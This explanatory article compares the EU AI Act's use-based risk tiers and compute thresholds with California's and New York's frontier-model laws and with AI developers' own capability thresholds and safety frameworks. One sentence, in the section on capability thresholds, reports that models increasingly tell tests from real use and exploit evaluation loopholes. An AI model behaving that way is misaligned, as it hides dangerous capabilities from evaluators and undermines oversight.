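# Legal risk tiers for AI and developers' own capability thresholds

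## What risk tiers and capability thresholds are

Risk tiers and capability thresholds separate AI systems that need ordinary care from those that need more. A *legal tier* is a risk category that a law defines, with duties for whatever falls in it. The best-known tiers are in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by what people use them for, and the largest AI models by how much computing went into training them. A *developer threshold* is a line that a company sets for its own models, past which it says it will add safeguards or hold back. The company publishes its thresholds, tests and planned safeguards in a *safety framework*. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

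In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Article 3* defines a *provider* as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether free or paid. A *deployer* is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for private non-professional use. A firm that sells software for screening job applications is a provider, and an employer who uses it to screen applicants is a deployer. A *general-purpose AI model* can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into many different products. *Systemic risk* is large-scale risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold rises over time, because the most advanced model of one year is ordinary a year or two later.

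### The five parts of a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics wrote at the request of the state's governor, treats a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anything that exceeds a set value on some measure gets more scrutiny. In one of its examples, US banks with $250 billion or more in total assets count as "systemically important", and the Federal Reserve supervises them more closely.

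That rule has five parts, as does any tier or threshold for AI: the thing classified (a bank), the trigger (assets of $250 billion), the measurement (taken from the bank's accounts), the consequence (closer supervision), and the power to decide each of the other four. Congress wrote the figure, the bank draws up the accounts, and the Federal Reserve supervises. A developer threshold has the same parts, but the company that built the model holds the powers itself. It writes the trigger, runs or commissions the tests, chooses the safeguards, and can revise the document that sets the threshold.

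Discussions of AI thresholds often combine the trigger with the consequence. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 experts, and its questionnaire defined a capability threshold by both a model's capabilities and the adequacy of its safeguards. The paper noted that others use the term for capabilities alone and count safeguards as the response. It used a separate term, "red line", for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Defining thresholds by capabilities alone makes comparison easier because it separates the trigger (what the model can do) from the consequence (what the company must then do about it).

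*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* discusses when a quantity used for a threshold can first be measured, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check the result. Timing matters because a threshold that can be measured only after a model's release cannot trigger duties about how to train that model. Outside checking matters because firms that alone decide whether a rule covers them tend to decide that it does not, as the report says many did under earlier AI policy in New York.

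Even a well-measured threshold is crude, because most risks rise gradually and a threshold divides them at a single point. Developers of two models that pose nearly the same risk can therefore have very different duties.

### Four kinds of trigger

Risk tiers and thresholds for AI rely on four main kinds of trigger: how a system is used, how much computing went into a model, what the model can do, and how much harm it is likely to cause.

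A *use* trigger depends on what the system is for. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* sorted specific uses into four levels, from unacceptable to minimal risk. Its draft ban on "social scoring", for instance, covered public authorities that rate people's trustworthiness and then treat them unjustifiably badly. A use trigger is closely tied to the setting in which someone might be harmed, and a regulator can apply it without testing the technology. But a seller can keep the use vague, because Article 3 takes a system's "intended purpose" from the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documents. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) raised this problem with the draft's ban on manipulative systems in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They argued that vendors could sell general-purpose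 systems that customers reconfigure, and that few vendors would admit they intend to manipulate. Their point is stronger now that general-purpose chatbots are mass products and one model serves thousands of uses.

A *compute threshold* is based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single operation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, notes that compute is fairly easy to understand and measure, that developers can estimate it before training starts, and that so far models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But compute measures danger only indirectly. As training methods improve, a smaller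 model can reach a harmful capability while staying under the threshold, and evaluators can spend their time on large harmless models above it. The forum would use compute at most as a first filter.

LawAI, a research institute on AI law, adds that fixed compute thresholds go out of date. Developers can distil a large model into a small one, or let a model do more computing when it answers and less in training. The experts in the survey widely agreed that compute alone should not be used to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk. Some listed outside verification among the advantages of compute, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that checking the amount of compute may require a view into the developer's own computers. The report says an outside tester may, however, be able to reproduce capability test results.

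A *capability threshold* is defined by something a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Companies often define these thresholds in terms of *uplift*, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Capability is more closely tied to the hazard than compute is, and it is easier to measure than risk. But a capability threshold leaves out the circumstances in which people will use the model, and it depends on tests that can miss things. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. This seems to me the most serious problem with any of the four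 kinds of threshold, because a capability threshold can't be more reliable than the test used to check it.

A *risk threshold* combines an amount of harm with its probability. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Aviation regulators already limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and they have accident records and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. AI developers have little of either, and it is hard to defend a probability for a kind of attack that has never happened. Whoever sets a risk threshold must also say openly how much harm is acceptable, which the other triggers do not require.

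Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend combining risk and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which capabilities would bring a model to that point, and base its day-to-day decisions on those capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum likewise calls capability thresholds an effective compromise between compute and risk thresholds. Most of its members had already adopted them, so its endorsement alone is weak evidence. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* also argues that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define the acceptable level of risk.

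The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is the definition a risk threshold would need. However, the Act bases its main categories on use and compute. Its drafters created the categories because of risk, but chose triggers that an official could apply without estimating it.

### Two origins

The EU's tiers grew out of product-safety law, under which a manufacturer shows that a product meets set requirements before selling it, and national authorities monitor the market afterwards. The Commission published its AI proposal on 21 April 2021, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius traced much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 EU decision on the marketing of products. The proposal also adopted product-safety institutions, including the "market surveillance authorities" that police other goods.

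Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the law as a hybrid of product safety and the protection of fundamental rights, and argue that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions. For example, an engineer can test whether a lift's brakes hold, but no comparable test settles whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*). By then it also covered general-purpose models, which fit badly into a scheme based on specific uses. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

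Developer thresholds came from a different worry, that a new model might have a dangerous ability nobody had planned. Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which each new car model might develop a new and dangerous power. It credited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR, with first suggesting a policy to address this risk.

Anthropic (2023) put the first such policy into effect on 19 September 2023. The policy defined "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A chess program would be at level 1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, and reserved level 3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of acting autonomously. Each higher level had stricter rules for guarding the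 model against theft and for releasing it. The company would pause if it became able to build models before it was able to meet the rules for them.

Anthropic acknowledged a limit to the biological analogy: the highest biosafety levels cover known pathogens, whereas the higher AI levels described systems nobody had built. It therefore left level 4 undefined and promised to define it before training a level 3 model. The levels have since become less central to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the table of contents of version 3.4 lists them in an appendix.

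OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. It graded models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI would grade each model before and after adding safeguards. It would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards, and continue developing only those that scored high or below. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

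Governments then asked the rest of the industry to do something similar. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signed by sixteen companies. In the text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework was to include thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and an explanation of how the company had chosen them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

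The promise is strongly worded, but it left most decisions to the signatories. They could base thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which a model is used. They would take input from their home governments "as appropriate", and each would judge for itself whether the remaining risk was low enough. The commitments were voluntary, and compliance was patchy. Six of the original sixteen signatories, including IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung Electronics, do not appear on METR's December 2025 list of companies with published policies.

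At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. This would include agreeing when a model's capabilities pose severe risks without safeguards.

The legal and corporate approaches have since begun to merge. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Some of those laws now require large developers to set their own thresholds. This makes it harder to tell how power is divided between legislatures and companies than it was in 2023, when each threshold clearly belonged to one or the other.

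Developers know their models best, but they lose money when a threshold stops a release. Legislators have the authority to decide what risk the public should bear, but they have found it easier to legislate about uses and FLOP than about dangerous abilities. Most of the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. That leaves open who should choose the trigger, who should measure it, who should decide what happens when it is met, and who should be able to change the threshold.

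## How the EU AI Act sorts AI systems by use

Under the EU AI Act, a company finds its AI system's tier by answering questions in order. Does Article 5 ban the practice? If not, is the system a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one? Does Annex III list its use? If so, does the exemption in Article 6(3) apply? Does Article 50 require anyone to tell people that they are dealing with AI? If every answer is no, almost none of these rules apply, apart from a general duty in Article 4 to help staff learn about AI.

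Commentators, including Teichmann in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, often describe the Act's categories as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The pyramid hides an overlap between levels. A high-risk system that interacts directly with people also brings disclosure duties under Article 50, so providers have to check that article even when a system is already classed as high-risk.

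The Act does not cover AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes, AI built solely for scientific research, or most testing before a system goes on the market. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows these exclusions and the rest of the wording as it has stood since July 2026.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in the Act. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But they contain dozens of worked examples, and national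 authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

### Prohibited practices

Article 5 now bans ten practices. It prohibits selling or using AI that manipulates people into decisions likely to cause significant harm, or that exploits their age, disability or economic situation to the same end. It also prohibits using AI to score people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. Unlike the version in the 2021 draft, this last ban also covers private firms.

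The other bans from 2024 concern predicting crime from a person's profile alone, scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, inferring emotions at work or in education, inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data, and live biometric identification by police in public places.

Most of these bans are narrower than they sound. An employer may use AI to infer workers' emotions for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live face recognition to look for abduction victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The police need a national law that permits this and authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. So even in the highest risk tier, the same technology can be legal or illegal depending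 on who uses it and why.

The July 2026 amendments added bans on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados. Selling such a system is illegal if making the material is its intended purpose. Unusually, it is also illegal if the system lacks adequate safeguards and its design or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The provider of a general image generator therefore can't avoid the bans by declaring a harmless purpose.

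### Safety components and regulated products

The product route to the high-risk tier has two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. AI in medical devices is a typical case. The AI Act therefore relies on older safety law to determine which products are dangerous enough to need an outside assessment.

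Under the July amendments, AI used only for convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that controls a lift's brakes would be in the tier, but software that only shortens waiting times normally would not.

The amendments also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* attributes the move to concern that the machinery law and the AI Act would overlap. An AI system in a Section B product can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but most of the Act, including its high-risk duties, does not apply to it directly. Those duties have to come through the law on that product, whereas they apply directly to the provider of a high-risk recruitment tool.

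### The uses in Annex III

Annex III covers stand-alone systems, not those that form part of a regulated product. It names eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration and border control; and justice and democratic processes. The annex lists particular uses within each area, and only those uses can make a system high-risk under it.

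In education, for example, it covers AI that decides admissions, marks students' work, judges what level of education suits someone, or watches for cheating. Under essential services, it covers AI that assesses people's eligibility for public benefits, scores their credit, prices their life or health insurance, or sorts emergency calls.

The draft guidelines draw fine boundaries. AI that assesses a company's creditworthiness from its accounts is outside the tier, because the annex protects natural persons. An accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering is not doing law enforcement, because it is meeting its own legal obligations, not acting on behalf of the police. Software uses biometric data if it tracks a suspect by their gait, but not if it tracks them by their red scarf.

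The Act classifies recruitment tools by whose decision they support. A system that ranks applicants for an employer is high-risk, while one that ranks vacancies for a job-seeker is not. A tool that rewrites a job-seeker's CV to improve their chances is not high-risk either, because the job-seeker controls it and the employer never sees its advice.

Adding a human reviewer does not take an AI system out of the high-risk tier. The European Commission reasons that human review does not change a system's purpose, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In one of its examples, recruiters may override an AI ranking of candidates, but the tool is still high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to their decision.

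### The Article 6(3) exemption

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still fall outside the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. Under Article 6(3), a system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

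AI tools that schedule job interviews or check whether an applicant's bar membership number is genuine qualify as procedural. A tool that looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring can qualify under the condition on decision patterns. A tool that labels documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" does not qualify, because choosing a label means evaluating the evidence.

A system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or their performance at work. Most tools that score or rank individuals therefore don't qualify. A provider also can't split a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules and exempt them one by one, because the Commission would assess the combination as a single system. It applies the same rule to AI agents whose linked actions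 together serve a high-risk purpose.

The conditions for the exemption describe tasks, which are easier to check than risks. On the Commission's reading, the exemption doesn't work as a risk threshold, because nobody separately assesses how much risk a system poses. A system is exempt if it meets one of the conditions, even if some risk remains, and high-risk if it meets none, however safe its provider can show it to be.

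### What high-risk providers and deployers must do

High-risk systems are legal, but their providers have many duties before and after sale. For stand-alone systems, these duties have been postponed and will apply from December 2027.

The provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. As part of this process, it must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it could not remove, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance.

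Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider must examine them for bias. The provider must also write technical documentation that lets authorities assess compliance, and keep it for ten years. The system must log events automatically, be robust and secure against attack, and come with instructions that state its accuracy and known limits.

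Human oversight is partly a design requirement. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. A button that lets a recruiter reject the AI's ranking is therefore not enough if the recruiter cannot tell when the ranking is wrong.

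Before sale, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider does this itself. In the remaining area, biometrics, providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official standards or specifications, and otherwise need an outside assessor. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, and in most cases registers the system in an EU database.

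The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace.

Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must also assess how an AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

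### Disclosure, and everything else

Article 50 covers uses of AI that could deceive people. A provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way. Whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with some exceptions, and whoever uses an emotion recognition system on people must tell them.

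These duties are light compared with those of the high-risk tier. Teichmann considers this proportionate, since smaller risks get lighter rules. The Act sets no specific duties for the many remaining AI systems, such as spam filters and AI in video games, but other laws still apply to them.

### One chatbot model, four uses

Suppose a firm builds four tools on the same chatbot model. The model is identical in each, but the tier is not.

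| Use | Result under the Act | Deciding provision |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting marketing copy | Not high-risk; the provider marks generated text | No listed use; Article 50 |
| Answering customers | Not high-risk; customers must know it is a machine | Article 50 |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | Annex III, employment |
| Inferring employees' emotions from faces or voices | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons | Article 5 |

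Tools that write marketing copy are the easiest to classify, unless the copy advertises jobs. A tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt from the high-risk category because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the tool chooses the qualifications itself, the European Commission considers it high-risk, because those choices affect who can get the job. A tool that targets a job advertisement at particular people is also high-risk, because it influences who hears about the vacancy.

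The customer-service tool needs only a disclosure as long as it just answers questions. If the firm adds a feature that detects anger in a caller's voice, the tool becomes an emotion recognition system. Such systems are legal but high-risk outside work and education.

The ranking tool is in the high-risk tier because it evaluates candidates, and the exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply because the tool profiles them. Its provider must meet all the duties for high-risk systems, and the employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. An ordinary private employer does not have to carry out the fundamental rights assessment that would be required of a public employer.

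Systems that infer emotions are harder to classify than the table suggests because their legal status depends on the input data. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, and the Commission counts facial expressions and typing rhythm as biometric, but not the words typed. A chatbot that infers stress from a webcam is therefore illegal at work. One that infers stress from the wording of staff emails is probably outside the ban, though a court might read the ban more broadly because the clause itself does not mention biometric data. If the employer uses the result to monitor or evaluate staff, the email tool is high-risk under the employment heading of Annex III.

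### Who classifies the system

The provider classifies its own system before putting it on the market, based mostly on the intended purpose that the provider states. If the provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption, it must write down its reasons and register the system. National authorities can ask for the reasons and overrule the classification.

A general-purpose chatbot is hard to classify by intended purpose because it has no single purpose. The European Commission proposes that if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising shows recruiters using the system to sort CVs. Providers of general-purpose chatbots therefore have a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses clearly wherever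 they describe the product.

Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider and takes on the provider's duties. An employer who turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants could be responsible for the technical documentation, bias checks and conformity assessment. The original provider normally has to help by providing information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

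Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it to have a written agreement on technical help. It is not clear how an employer would get one from a supplier that had forbidden the use. A company that cannot see inside the model will probably have to vouch for it instead of the company that trained it. The Commission plans separate guidelines on Article 25, which will matter a great deal for chatbots.

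### Objections to sorting by use, and the defence

The Act's lists contain no figures for the probability or severity of harm. They reflect political judgements about which decisions matter most to people and where people have least power to object. For example, the Act treats inferring emotions as too dangerous in an office but tolerable in a shop, and it lists life and health insurance but not car insurance.

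The Act gives the Commission criteria for adding uses to Annex III, including how many people a system could harm, how dependent they are on the outcome, and how easily it could be reversed. The Act does not weight these criteria, but it requires a new use to pose at least as much risk as systems already on the list. If the original choices were too strict or too lax, later additions will therefore tend to be as well.

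Teichmann answers that harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy are hard to quantify, and that weighing them takes ethical and political judgement as well as technical analysis. This is a fair defence of the lists, since an elected legislature is suited to making such judgements, but a weaker defence of what happens inside the high-risk tier. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify what level is acceptable or who decides. In practice the provider makes the first judgement, and for most Annex III systems no outside body checks it before sale.

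Teichmann reads the rule as a version of "as low as reasonably practicable", a safety engineering principle that lets a manufacturer stop reducing risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Act's wording does not clearly support this reading, because it calls for reducing risk as far as is "technically feasible", which on its face leaves no room for cost. Two honest providers of recruitment software could stop at very different levels of bias and both believe they had complied.

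The better argument for sorting by use is that harm from AI often depends more on the setting than on the technology. A ranking algorithm that picks the wrong advertising slogan costs a firm some sales, but the same algorithm used in hiring can shut disabled applicants out of jobs without their learning why. The Commission justifies the recruitment entry on the grounds that hiring is the main way into the labour market and that employers know far more about the process than candidates do.

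Even a crude CV filter can discriminate as effectively as the best chatbot, and no threshold based on capability or computing power would cover it. Rules based on use also continue to apply when the provider switches to a newer model, and they spare the many firms whose AI does nothing sensitive.

This defence works best where the use is visible. An employer that uses AI to rank applicants has a vendor, a contract and rejected candidates who may complain. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a pathogen doesn't declare that purpose, and no provider lists such help as an intended purpose. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse, but such misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk. The Commission's strict reading for general-purpose systems doesn't change this, because it only brings in uses that Annex III already lists.

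The two newest bans show that a use-based law can do better by considering what a system can readily produce and whether its safeguards are adequate. This test is close to how many AI companies define their own thresholds. Lawmakers adopted it for sexual images, where a regulator can check what a product can produce by trying it. Testing whether a chatbot gives real help with a biological weapon is much harder, and neither Article 5 nor Annex III lists such help. The Act leaves this danger to separate rules for general-purpose models, which start from computing power instead of use.

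## How laws pick out the most capable models by computing power

Lawmakers added the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared during the legislative process, according to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation. They singled out the most powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them. California and New York have since done the same, with a threshold ten times higher.

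### The EU category of systemic risk

Only a general-purpose model can enter the top category. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. Training a model with a billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. However, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, because it does one job, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP can still qualify.

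Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The market impact can come from the number of people the model reaches or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A flaw that thousands of products inherit from the same model might therefore qualify, unlike a badly configured chatbot at one shop.

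Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 2026, a model is in the category if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators should assess with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Nobody could sort models quickly by that test alone, so the Act also treats training compute as evidence of capability. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also put a model in the category by decision if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

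### Notification, rebuttal and designation

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it. Developers reserve their computing well in advance, so under the guidelines, they should estimate the total to within 30% before the main training run starts, and notify the Commission then if the estimate is over 10^25. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, because later training can take the model over it.

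The provider may argue in its notification that the model is an exception, but it carries the burden of proof. The most promising argument is that the model does not match the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission wants benchmark results to support this, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and it also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, because it regards them as a way of managing systemic risk. The duties apply while the Commission decides. They end if it accepts the argument, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

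The standard rises with the most advanced models, so a model could leave the category when its rivals improve. The European Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the category may change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation" to more advanced models. Societal adaptation matters more for safety, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become less dangerous when a better model appears, unless society has meanwhile become better at stopping or surviving an attack.

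The Commission can also designate models under the threshold. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute (or the cost, time or energy) used for training, and the kinds of input and output. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* shows that the Act's recitals also mention the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission can therefore consider a small model that can act on its own or has millions of users. A scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the Commission an alert. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

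artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the four duties that follow. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those from developing the model;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

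The law uses compute to decide which providers must look for dangerous capabilities. These duties don't specify any capability that is too dangerous to release, and the law leaves what counts as dangerous largely to the Code of Practice and the providers.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained or begun training such a model. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

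All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply but doesn't measure how dangerous its model is. A start-up with billions from investors and few sales could train a model above the threshold and be subject only to the lighter duties. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, which might require another law.

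California's threshold is also more rigid than the EU's, because it is part of a definition. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations cannot get an exemption by showing that the model is mediocre, and the state cannot designate a model below the threshold on the grounds that it is unusually capable.

New York began with a different test. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made from them by *knowledge distillation* if the distilled model's own computing cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

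The legislature then amended the Act to match California's law more closely, replacing the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final Act also covers the same models as California's law, whose definition does not mention distillation. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

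### How to estimate training compute

A language model learns from *tokens*, which are short pieces of text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

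The European Commission gives this formula for large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. A provider can instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 200,000 chip-hours at 50% of a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists the same figure. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table compares models of these sizes with one as large as xAI's Grok-3, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

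| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose, with no presumption of systemic risk | Not covered |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | Not covered |
| Grok-3 scale | 4.6 × 10^26 | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | Covered, with heavier duties if the developer passes the revenue test |

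More training data can move a model of the same size into another category. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross the EU threshold at about 24 trillion tokens, and the 405-billion-parameter model would cross the American one at about 41 trillion.

Other companies can adapt these models without taking on the original provider's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifying someone else's model makes a company a provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

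The formula covers only training on a fixed body of text, but the legal total includes more. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The EU guidelines generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of separate models that score the main model's answers.

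### Why legislators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, adds another advantage to those the Frontier Model Forum lists. Compute tracks what a developer spends, so the rules apply to the companies with the most resources. In 2024 the Commission estimated that reaching 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros, so the threshold excluded most universities and small firms without the need for a separate revenue test.

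Early measurement matters most for the EU's duties, because a provider has to assess risks from developing a model and cannot test the model's capabilities before it exists.

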